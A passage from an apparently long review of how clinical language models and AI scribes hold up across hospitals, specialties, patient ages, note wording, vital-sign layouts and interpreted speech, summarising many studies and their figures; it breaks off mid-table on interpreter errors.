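One reason is that the right label for a word depends on the specialty. In a birth note, "difficult" often describes a delivery and is neutral. The Boston summaries contained phrases such as "a difficult historian", which means a patient who gives a confusing account, and the labellers counted that as stigmatising.

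The way the team chose the excerpts probably added to the fall. They drew the New York excerpts at random, and only 42 of the 55 words on their list occurred in the birth notes. From Boston they took five excerpts for each of the 55 words, so 65 of the 275 Boston excerpts, almost a quarter, centred on words that did not appear in the classifier's training data.

The team also prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, with the excerpt and its key word, without training it on New York notes. It scored 0.78 on the birth notes and 0.60 in Boston. That is a drop of 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the trained classifier, so much of the classifier's drop might have happened to any model because the Boston excerpts were harder.

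The reverse test had a lower starting score and a smaller drop. A classifier trained on the Boston summaries, which come from many specialties, scored 0.80 on them and 0.71 on birth notes. Landi and colleagues conclude that a change of specialty matters more than a change of hospital, but their data can't show which mattered more because both changed together.

### Who wrote the note

An older study, *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (Xie, Terman and colleagues, 2023), did separate the two. The team had fine-tuned small models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The models classified each patient as free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify from the note. They also extracted the words that gave the frequency of seizures or the date of the last one. The team then tested the models on notes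 by other neurologists at Penn, Penn clinicians outside neurology, and epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan.

Extraction was almost as accurate in Michigan as at Penn. The output was right for 89% of Michigan notes on seizure frequency and 87% on the last seizure, compared with 90% and 88% for specialists' notes at Penn. Classification accuracy fell more, by 12 percentage points in Michigan. Within Penn, it fell by 17 points on general neurologists' notes and another 12 on notes from outside neurology. The classifier was therefore more accurate on notes by epilepsy specialists in another state than on notes by non-specialists in the same health system.

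The non-specialists' notes were still readable. Two people who labelled them for seizure freedom agreed about as well on the general neurologists' notes as people had on the epilepsy specialists', and only slightly less on the rest. The most consistent difference was in the text around the relevant sentence. An epilepsy specialist's note is mainly about epilepsy, while a cardiologist's may mention seizures in one line and then discuss the heart.

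When a note contained an answer to one of the extraction questions, the overlap between the model's text and the correct text was at least 0.11 lower for notes from outside neurology than for the specialists' notes. Averaging over all notes hid part of this decline. The overall score for extracting seizure frequency rose by 0.12, because only 7% of the notes from outside neurology stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models were good at returning nothing when there was nothing to find.

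The team also had to adapt the Penn software to Michigan's notes. The software looked for the section headed "History of Present Illness" or "Interval History" and passed only that to the model. Some Michigan notes had no such heading, so the team added other phrases to search for, but even then only 85% of the passages contained all the correct information. The Michigan scores may also be slightly too high, because one reviewer judged the output against each note instead of labelling the notes beforehand.

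### Japanese and Chinese text

Notes from a different specialty differ in both writing style and medical content. *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* (2025) separates the two using Japanese notes. Ten physicians from different institutions each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases as progress notes, in the style they used at work. This gave 100 notes, with each case written in ten styles. The models had been trained on published case reports to mark the names of diseases.

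On the progress notes, the F1 score of a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 78.4% to 69.8%, and the score of a smaller, older BERT model fell from 73.7% to 59.8%. The Llama model's scores varied little from one physician to another, but BERT did very badly on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians, so for the larger model at least, an unfamiliar disease was a bigger problem than an unfamiliar style. This fits the epilepsy results. However, the progress notes were written for the experiment, and real ones are probably messier.

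GPT-4o, which was given one labelled example instead of training, lost only 3.5 points. But it started at 53.4%, so it still did worse on the new notes than the fine-tuned BERT.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, trained MacBERT, a small Chinese model, to sort patients' messages to one hospital's online service into eight kinds of request, such as renewing a prescription or explaining a test result. They then tested it on 497 messages from Haodf, a national consultation website in China. For comparison, they prompted two larger models that were not trained on the task, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II.

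| Model | F1, first hospital | F1, national website | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.59 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, prompted | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.21 |

These are the figures in the body of the paper; its abstract gives a much lower one, 0.19, for HuatuoGPT-II on the website.

Performance fell twice as much for the larger models as for MacBERT, which had trained on the first hospital's messages. The larger models had not, so overfitting to those messages can't explain their drop. A more likely explanation is that the categories fit the website's messages less well. The team derived the eight kinds of request from the first hospital's messages, and the website has more people asking for a first opinion and fewer managing a long-term illness. A poorer fit makes the task harder for every model, but MacBERT had at least trained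 on thousands of examples of what the labellers meant by each category. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two larger models might have done better with a few examples in the prompt.

This and ChatGPT's results in Pakistan make it hard to say in general whether broad or specialised models perform better in new settings. The Pakistani notes are also a weak test of how models handle other languages, because doctors in Pakistan generally write notes in English.

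### Two models that transferred well

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a family of models called Lang1 from web text and 80 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of records from NYU Langone, a New York health system. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version on NYU discharge notes to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Its AUROC was 77% at NYU and 66.4% on notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston database.

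Lang1 transferred well despite the gap between those two numbers. The same model fine-tuned on Boston notes reached only 67.7% there, and the two versions' margins of error, about 1.5 points either way, overlap. Without fine-tuning it scored 51.6%, which is close to guessing. So Lang1 had already learned in New York nearly everything it could learn from the Boston training notes. Even so, at 66%, the model ranks a patient who will return above one who won't only about two times in three.

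Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a model on operation reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to fill in the fields of a national registry that record which procedures the surgeon carried out. On the main campus, the average F1 was 0.84 for common procedures and 0.30 for those that occur in fewer than 5% of operations. They report that the model also generalised well to two satellite hospitals, Hillcrest and Fairview, but they tested only the common procedures there because the satellites had too few of the rarer ones.

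These two models differ from the ones that did badly in several ways, one of which is that their answers have a fixed meaning. Returning to hospital within 30 days is the same event in New York and Boston, and a national registry defines what counts as a valve replacement. Whether "difficult" is stigmatising, or whether a message is about follow-up or rehabilitation, depends much more on who is judging. Similarly, when the epilepsy models were moved to Michigan, they held up better at finding a date written in the note than at deciding whether the patient counted as seizure-free.

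The amount of training data matters too. NYU had more than 600,000 notes labelled for readmission and Cleveland Clinic had tens of thousands of operation reports, while the birth-notes classifier learned from about 600 excerpts. Lang1 also passed a harder test than the Cleveland Clinic model did, because the Cleveland hospitals belong to one health system and may share templates.

### Local fine-tuning

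The recovery in Pakistan required little computing. The team trained on at most 160 notes, and each run took one to three hours on a single rented graphics processor. The main demand was on clinicians' time, because they had to label the notes. The number of notes a hospital needs will vary with the task, but Xie and colleagues found in earlier work that their epilepsy models stopped improving after about 100 training notes.

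Training on another hospital's notes can work better than training on local ones. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small general model, Llama 3.2 1B, and tested it on predicting readmissions in Boston. It reached an AUROC of 60.8% when fine-tuned on NYU's notes and 58.3% when fine-tuned on Boston's own. NYU had more labelled notes, and when the researchers cut its set to Boston's size, the two versions did about equally well. For a question that means the same thing everywhere, a hospital with few labelled notes may do better to train on a large set from elsewhere.

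Fine-tuning also changes what the model is validated for. After training on Pakistani notes, the four medical models had F1 scores of only 0.42 to 0.62 for the same concepts in US notes. A hospital that adapts a tool to its own records can't keep relying on the maker's test results, and a hospital group that adapts it to one site should test it again at the others.

Many hospitals can't fine-tune a model because that requires access to its weights or a vendor that offers the service. A clinic that subscribes to an AI scribe usually has neither, but it can still label a sample of its own notes and measure how well the tool performs on them.

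### Children

In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, on 228,104 emergency visits to two children's hospitals in Northern California. They paired visits at random and asked the model which child needed care more urgently, so guessing would be right half the time. The correct answer was the child staff had scored as more urgent on a five-level triage scale.

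The model was right for 73% of pairs. It did best when the difference was large, with 96% for pairs from opposite ends of the scale. When both children were in the same age group, it was right for 72% to 79%. Other pairs were much more uneven:

| More urgent child | Less urgent child | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Adolescent | 89% |
| Adolescent | Infant | 52% |

The model tended to prioritise the younger child. The direction of the error is more useful to staff than the average, because they can use it to decide which patients to check. If staff used a tool like this to help order a waiting room, a seriously ill teenager among babies would be the patient most at risk of being placed too low.

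Earlier research found that triage staff have the same tendency, often rating younger children as too urgent and older ones as not urgent enough. The model favoured younger children even relative to staff scores that already favoured them, so Narang and colleagues argue that its real bias is probably larger than the one they measured. Fine-tuning on those scores would not remove the bias, since the model would learn it from the staff along with their skill.

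The team also checked the model's choices against what later happened to the children. The model picked out the child who was later admitted in 85% of pairs, compared with 91% for the staff's triage scores. It did at least as well as the scores at identifying which child would spend longer in intensive care or die within 30 days, though only 217 pairs involved a death. The model may have had an advantage because the notes came from clinicians who saw the child after triage, and so could include things the triage nurse did not yet know.

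The model performed worse than an older model had on adults in a similar study. Narang and colleagues suggest that general models are trained on less text about children, but they could not check this.

Research on children covers some ages much better than others. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies from 2023 to 2025. Only nine reported including children aged five or under, and 24 did not break down the ages, so a claim that a tool "works in children" may rest mainly on data from teenagers. Seven studies had fewer than 50 patients, and 27 used records in English. Thirty used existing models without further training on children's notes.

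### Suicidal thoughts in surgical patients

A model can do well overall on a new patient group and still do worse on the task that matters most. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to find 13 symptoms in clinical notes. Most of the training notes came from patients with COVID-19. The team tested the models on patients with an implanted vagus nerve stimulator, which treats epilepsy and depression, and on patients who had had other major surgery.

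The paper describes performance in the two groups as equivalent. The largest model's F1 for seizures was 0.98 in the nerve-stimulation patients and 0.91 in the surgical patients. However, its sensitivity for suicidal thoughts was 100% in the nerve-stimulation patients and 80% in the surgical patients, where it missed one in five of the notes that recorded such thoughts.

An overall score can hide a gap like this because most notes don't mention most symptoms. If 10 notes in 1,000 record suicidal thoughts and a model misses two of them but makes no other errors, its accuracy for that symptom is still 99.8%. The team's main measure gave more weight to common labels, and "absent" was the most common. They also report results for the rarer labels separately, and those results showed the gap.

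The size of the gap is very uncertain. The surgical test group had only six patients, with 105 notes between them, so one patient could account for much of the gap. The smallest model showed the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 30% in the nerve-stimulation patients and 50% in the surgical ones. Surgical patients were also not entirely new to the models, since the training data included notes from two others. Thakkar and colleagues still advise against assuming that the tool can detect psychiatric risk outside the patients it was validated for. That seems right, given how much harm a missed case could do.

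### Where the correct answers come from

All of these scores depend on the labels, and *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used 46 general models to label each of 29 conditions as present or absent in 380 notes. The notes were 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from Boston.

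According to the labels, 1 of the 180 NIH patients and 53 of the 200 Boston patients had anaemia from blood loss, and 4% of the NIH patients and 24% of the Boston patients had peptic ulcer disease. Some of this difference must be real, because the hospitals treat different patients. But a medical student labelled all the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled all the Boston ones. A senior radiologist spot-checked their work, but no note was labelled independently by two people. If the resident was readier than the student to count an old or minor problem, some of the difference would come from the labelling rather than the patients.

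The team pooled the two sets, so the results don't show how well a model that works at one hospital would work at the other. The best models had F1 scores just above 70%, including Llama 3.3 70B at 72.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.2% and GPT-4o at 70.7%. Results varied widely by condition. The GPT and Claude models averaged about 93% for high blood pressure and 76% to 77% for drug abuse, which only nine patients had. Nobody measured how often two people would have agreed on the labels, so it is unclear how many of the apparent errors were really made by the models.

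When researchers have measured agreement between annotators, it has sometimes been modest. In the Japanese study, two experienced annotators marked exactly the same words for 61 of 87 disease names in a sample. We can hardly expect a model to match labels much more closely than trained people match each other. Lee and colleagues examined some of their model's mistakes and found that it missed one valve replacement because the software had retrieved an unfinished version of the operation note. Recorded outcomes such as readmission avoid disagreements between readers, but they suit only questions about what happened next.

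Even good labels would not show how an error affects a patient. If the tool misses a mention of suicidal thoughts, the result could be disastrous when nobody else is reading the old notes, but there may be no harm when the patient's psychiatrist wrote the note yesterday. All 40 studies in the review by Huang and colleagues were retrospective, and none tested a model in routine clinical use.

These tests also cover older models than the ones hospitals can now buy. The newest general model tested is the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini, and the commercial models in the NIH study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer errors on average, but a new version can still be worse in some respects. Mukherjee and colleagues found that newer open models tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more conditions. Qwen 2 72B found 69% of the conditions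 in the notes, while its successor, Qwen 2.5 72B, found 58%. A hospital that keeps a labelled set of its own notes can rerun the test whenever a vendor changes the model, and would see a drop of that size before it affected patients.

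## Controlled experiments on the wording, layout and numbers of a note

When a model does worse on another hospital's notes, the patients, the writers and the labels have usually all changed. In a controlled experiment, researchers change only one feature of a text and compare the model's output on the two versions.

Some changes to a text should not affect a model's output. A patient's need for a doctor does not depend on whether she types in capitals, and a heart rate of 112 means the same under the label "HR" as under "heart rate". But if the heart rate goes from 80 to 130, the model's estimate of the patient's risk of death should rise. A fair assessment needs both kinds of change, because a model that ignored its input completely would pass every test that used only irrelevant changes.

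Two things can spoil such an experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different answers, and researchers need to ask about the original text more than once. If asking again changes 5% of the answers and the altered text changes 12%, the alteration accounts for 7 percentage points. The alteration can also change more than the researchers intended, especially when they use another language model to make it, as most of the teams below did.

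### Nine changes to patients' messages

In June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues reported a large experiment of this kind from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 questions from fictional cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people put health questions to doctors. They left out cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, then made nine altered versions of each message. They used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to swap or remove the gender words and to rewrite messages in an uncertain or a colourful tone, and made the other five changes with simple text-editing rules.

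Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. All four are now well out of date. Llama 3 8B then labelled each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician in person, or get a test, referral or other medical resource.

The table shows the effect on advice about managing at home, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the rate the team got when it asked about the unaltered message again. The last column covers only messages that had a clinician's answer for comparison.

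| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
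| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The paper reports an average shift to self-care of 4.6 percentage points, although the nine rows in its table average 3.8. Either way, roughly one message in 25 got advice to stay at home that it otherwise would not have. Advice about seeing a clinician shifted in the same direction by a similar amount, and advice about tests by about 1 point.

The changes to spacing and letter case are the cleanest evidence because they can't alter what a patient means, yet they still moved the advice by 5 to 7 points. A colourful rewrite might alter the meaning, since "really awful pain" is not quite the same complaint as "pain".

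Some answers became wrongly reassuring, but overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so others must have improved. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed either change.

The changes did more harm to women. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for female patients under most of the alterations, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. Extra spaces raised the error rate by about 7 points more for women than for men. Advice on whether to manage at home was often less stable for men, but more of the changes in women's advice wrongly recommended self-care. The team also removed gender words and asked each model to guess the patient's sex. Similar gaps appeared between the patients a model took for men and those it took for women, so removing "she" and "her" from a message may not remove the bias.

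In a separate test, the model had to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with each of the seven changes the team tried, whether the model read a written case or questioned a simulated patient. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as putting the text in lower case. This uniformity is surprising and suggests that something common to all the altered versions may have contributed.

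### The same cases given to people

A doctor might also respond differently to a breathless message and a calm one, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on altered cases. The 200 original cases yielded 800 texts in all. The models were the same as in the first study, apart from a larger version of Palmyra-Med. The paper calls its human readers clinicians, but they were 36 medical students. Three of them judged each text, and nobody saw two versions of the same case.

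The students recommended self-care far more often than the models did. By the team's measure, their decisions were also steadier when the gender or tone of a message changed. That measure was mutual information, which is high when the answer to one version of a case allows a good prediction of the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here a is the answer to the original (yes or no), b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum runs over the four combinations.

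The measure gives a low score to a model that nearly always gives the same answer, even if the model is perfectly consistent. Suppose a model answers no to self-care in 98% of cases and never changes its answer between versions of a note. Its mutual information is only 0.10, using natural logarithms. A student who answers yes half the time and changes one answer in ten scores 0.37. The models in this study almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores don't establish that they changed their advice more than the students did.

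The result for changes of format doesn't depend on that measure. The team had two copies of GPT-4 act out a consultation based on each of 100 written cases, one as doctor and one as patient, and then had GPT-4 summarise the patient's answers. The models gave much the same advice on these versions as on the original cases, but students who read the summaries recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, and they agreed with each other less. The summaries may have lost details that made the patients sound ill, or models may be better than people at reading text that models wrote. In either case, a hospital that has one model check another's summaries could miss an effect on the staff who read them.

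Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison in September 2026 with ten physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience. They measured accuracy, which avoids the problem with mutual information. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had read the unaltered version. The five models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These models are newer than the earlier four, but most had already been superseded.

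On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the cases were written in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on unaltered cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 4 points.

The rewriting could have changed the medical content, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over all the changes, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still lost about 3.5 points each, and Qwen2.5 lost 13. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting the cases this way left little room for it to fall. GPT-4o lost less than in the original analysis, which suggests that much of its original drop came from rewrites that physicians also read differently.

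Unlike those in the first study, these models tended to recommend care that physicians thought unnecessary, and altering the text often made this worse. Gourabathina and colleagues had warned in the 2025 paper that their results showed that advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction. A nurse therefore can't correct for an emotional message by assuming that the model has underrated it, but she can restate the facts plainly, ask again and see whether the advice stays the same.

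Nobody appears to have repeated the nine changes on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest test is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the patient messages, and when GPT-5.4 wrote them instead, the chatbots' average accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. This is encouraging, but changing the writer is a milder test than adding typing errors or deliberately changing the tone. The chatbots' instructions mattered more. Accuracy was 53% when they had to choose from four defined levels of urgency and 59% when they gave advice in a sentence of their own. With the freer instructions, they rated 40% of cases too urgent and only 1% not urgent enough.

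### One set of vital signs, three ways

Vital signs appear in records in many layouts. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested whether the layout affects what a model can do with the numbers. They took the vital signs of 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and presented the same measurements in three formats. An imaginary patient's readings might look like this:

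| Format | The same readings |
|---|---|
| Structured data | `temperature: 38.4, heartrate: 112, resprate: 24, o2sat: 93, sbp: 98, dbp: 60` |
| Fixed sentence | Temperature 38.4 °C, heart rate 112 bpm, respiratory rate 24 breaths/min, oxygen saturation 93%, blood pressure 98/60 mmHg. |
| Note style | Febrile to 38.4, BP 98/60, HR 112, RR 24, satting 93% |

For the note style, the team took wording from real patient notes and inserted the new values. Each patient had between 1 and 50 sets of readings. The 1,624 questions covered four tasks:

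- Retrieval: what was the heart rate at 08:15?
- Arithmetic: what was the mean arterial pressure at 08:15?
- Comparison: when did the oxygen saturation first fall below a given level?
- Aggregation: in how many readings was the heart too fast?

The team tested 17 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, first with structured data and then with data in note style.

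| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 99 | 97 → 94 | 87 → 72 | 79 → 62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96 | 97 → 93 | 95 → 83 | 83 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 96 | 96 → 92 | 94 → 79 | 74 → 62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 → 92 | 79 → 73 | 63 → 40 | 42 → 31 |
| MedGemma 4B | 98 → 91 | 71 → 69 | 2 → 2 | 16 → 15 |

The fixed sentences made little difference to the larger models, so turning data into prose was not the problem in itself. The note style did little harm to retrieval but lowered even GPT-5's scores on comparison and aggregation by about 15 points. Those two tasks require a model to go through every reading, whereas retrieval requires only one. A clinician who gets the right figure for this morning's potassium therefore learns little about whether the model can find the day the potassium began to rise.

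MedGemma, which is Gemma with further training on medical data, did far worse than Gemma at comparison. Another medical model, MediPhi, got 22% of the arithmetic questions right, while the general model it was built from got 76%. A medical label doesn't guarantee that a tool handles numbers well. But these models are small, and two medical models whose training included worked reasoning did better on comparison and aggregation in structured data than the model they were both built from.

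Some of the drop in performance on note-style text may come from the test itself. When the team checked 100 of its converted texts by hand, 4 contained a mistake. If each text covered a single set of readings, a patient with ten sets would have about a one in three chance of at least one faulty entry (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34). The model could then get a comparison or a count wrong even though it had read the text correctly. Length may also have contributed, since the note-style texts were more than twice as long as the fixed sentences.

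A narrower test avoids most of these difficulties. The team kept the fixed sentence and changed only its labels and units, then repeated the aggregation questions. This test did not include GPT-5.

| Model | Full labels and units | Labels abbreviated | Units dropped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 83% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60% | 54% | 58% | 45% |
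| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 33% | 40% | 31% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 31% | 34% | 33% | 37% |

The two best models lost 2 or 3 points, or about five of 201 questions, when the team made both changes. Phi and Gemma lost 13 to 15 points, and UltraMedical improved. Nguyen and colleagues advise clinicians to write units, including when they abbreviate. This is sensible with a small model running on a hospital's own computers, but it would help little with a stronger one. Abbreviations explain only a small part of GPT-4.1-mini's 10-point loss between the fixed sentence and the note style.

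### Reversing the order of a note

Clinicians differ over whether to begin with the history or the test results. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) tested how much the order matters for diagnosing appendicitis in children. The researchers started with tables of symptoms, blood tests and ultrasound findings from 202 patients in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf. A template turned each table into a first-person account, which Llama 3.1 8B reworded to sound more natural. To make a second version of each account, the researchers swapped the two halves of the templated text before Llama reworded it.

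| Model | Regensburg: original → reversed | Düsseldorf: original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75% → 51% | 72% → 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% → 62% | 71% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% → 58% | 70% → 76% |
| MedGemma 4B | 74% → 51% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% → 48% | 71% → 72% |

Three of the five models fell to about chance level in Regensburg, while all five became more accurate in Düsseldorf. The paper concentrates on the Regensburg losses and describes the Düsseldorf effect as less severe degradation, although its own figures show an improvement.

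Part of the explanation is that the three larger models diagnosed appendicitis more often when they read the reversed accounts. GPT-5.5's diagnoses rose from 103 to 124 in Regensburg and from 162 to 209 in Düsseldorf. Only 43% of the Regensburg children had appendicitis, against 76% of those in Düsseldorf, so extra diagnoses were much more likely to be right in Düsseldorf. A program that diagnosed appendicitis in every Düsseldorf child would have scored 76%, close to GPT-5.5's 80%.

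This doesn't explain everything. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 found more of the true cases but also raised more false alarms. In Regensburg, it raised many more false alarms and found two fewer true cases, so it became worse at telling the two groups apart. Llama's rewording may have damaged some of the reversed accounts. When the researchers checked a sample of 31 Regensburg accounts, they found errors in about 3% of the details. But most of the facts seem to have survived, because the researchers' own system lost only about 4 points at each hospital. That system used Llama 3.1 only to extract the values from the text, and a conventional statistical model made the diagnosis.

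Order may matter less when notes are more ordinary. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a triage experiment from September, jumbling a note lowered a Claude model's score by 0.12 when the model had only the first few pieces of it. Once the model had the whole note, the difference was 0.025, which could be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that order can affect even recent models, but they don't support a rule about which order is best.

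### Records that another model has lengthened

Hospital records increasingly contain model-written text, which other models then read. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with unsupported diagnoses appeared earlier, also tested the effect of extra text. They inserted notes into the same 300 records until the insertions made up between 5% and 50% of the total. Some insertions were a language model's summaries of the notes so far. Others, for comparison, were passages copied from earlier notes and standard template phrases, matched for length and position. Another model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary.

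All seven models that read the records were open models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They included Qwen3.8 27B and three versions of Gemma 4, all from 2026, and the older Llama 3.3 70B.

The summaries did some harm. When half the record consisted of summaries, a model acting as judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when the insertions were copied snippets. This difference is about half the usual variation between two attempts at the same summary, so it would be hard to notice in any one document, but the overlap with the doctor's own text fell slightly for all seven readers.

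Copied passages and template phrases of the same length barely changed the output, so length alone did not cause the harm. The team also had the model reword the copied notes while keeping their content. This made almost no difference, so a model's choice of words alone did not cause the harm either. Summaries written by Qwen3.8 affected Qwen3.8 and the main reader equally.

The remaining explanation is the content of the inserted summaries. After reading them, the main reader wrote longer hospital courses, each with about five more statements when summaries made up half the record. A smaller share of the statements matched the doctor's version, but few of the additions contradicted it, and some were probably true details the doctor had left out as unimportant. The summaries probably repeat minor findings until they look important, and a check for false statements would not catch this.

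The team extended the experiment with unsupported diagnoses to other models. Added diagnoses of a kind that often accompanies the patient's main illness reappeared 6% to 31% of the time, depending on the model. The two models rated most accurate repeated them most, and the one rated least accurate repeated them least. Longer additions were more likely to reappear than short ones. A model that extracts more from a record may also repeat more of its mistakes, so the source note still needs correcting even when the model is better.

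### When the output should change

The opposite failure is to miss a change that matters. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 admission notes of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and changed one detail at a time, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. They asked eight models to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital and length of stay in intensive care, then checked whether each estimate moved in the right direction. A model whose estimates moved at random would be right about half the time.

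The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-OSS-120B and two medical models. On average, the estimated risk of death moved in the right direction for 67% of the changes in vital signs. Individual models ranged from 55% for OpenBioLLM, one of the medical models, to 73% for Phi-4, a small general model. For length of stay, the average was 65%.

The team also made a short template for each patient that contained only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs. The average rose to 88% for risk of death and 81% for length of stay when the models were given these templates. The models could therefore interpret the numbers, but the numbers had less influence in a full note. Changing a vital sign reversed the prediction of survival or death in 22% of the templates and 4% of the full notes. Some of that difference is appropriate, because a patient's history should affect the prediction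 and one raised pulse rarely decides whether a person will live. But neither reason justifies an estimate that falls when the patient gets worse.

Results looked better on average. For most models, the mean estimate rose steadily as the vital signs became more abnormal, even in full notes. But a model that was right on average could still move its estimate the wrong way for about one patient in three, so a good average is little assurance to a doctor treating a single patient.

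Some of those apparent errors may be sound judgements, because the study's scale of severity is crude. It treats systolic blood pressures of 65 and 145 as equally far from normal. In intensive care, 65 is an emergency and 145 may be reassuring, so a model that lowered its estimate when the pressure rose from 110 to 145 would not necessarily be wrong. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that very low and very high values can have different effects.

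Details that should matter less than vital signs also affected the estimates. Changing only the recorded sex or ethnicity altered the predicted length-of-stay category in up to 23% of cases, depending on the model and the change. Most models predicted longer stays when a note described the patient as Black.

High accuracy was again misleading. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the eight models at predicting death from the templates, with 93% accuracy, but a program that predicted survival for everyone would also have scored 93%. The model switched its prediction after fewer than 2% of the thousands of changes to the vital signs, even though some of the new values were near-fatal.

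## AI scribes tested on accented, impaired and interpreted speech

The experiments on wording and layout all started with written text, but an AI scribe starts with sound, so a patient's words pass through several pieces of software before they reach the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps that most commercial scribes share. A microphone picks up every sound in the room, and the device turns the sound into numbers. A speech recogniser converts the numbers into the words that most probably produced them. Other software groups the speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. A language model turns the labelled transcript into a note in the clinic's chosen format.

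Each step works only from the output of the previous one. Unusual speech is most likely to cause errors at the recogniser. If a patient drops the ends of words, the sound may match a different word better than the one he meant. A third voice can cause errors at the labelling step, where correctly recognised words may be attributed to the wrong person. If a daughter mentions her own diabetes, her father's note may record it as his. The language model can correct some of these errors from context, but it can also turn a garbled phrase into a fluent but wrong sentence.

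To count such errors, researchers need to know what people said, which is easiest when they have planned the conversation. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, actors played eight consultations from briefs that clinicians had checked. The researchers gave the same recordings to seven scribes and compared each note with a human-corrected transcript. Acting also lets a team repeat a consultation with one thing changed and publish the recordings without breaching a patient's privacy.

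### Planted interpreter errors

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI scribes handle an interpreter's mistakes. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, played an English-speaking doctor, a Spanish-speaking patient and an interpreter in five scripted scenarios. The interpreter made 20 planned errors: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. In August 2025, the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, and vendor B's used GPT-4o.

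| Where the interpreter's error occurred | Planted errors | In vendor A's notes | In vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the patient | 10 | 8 | 10 |
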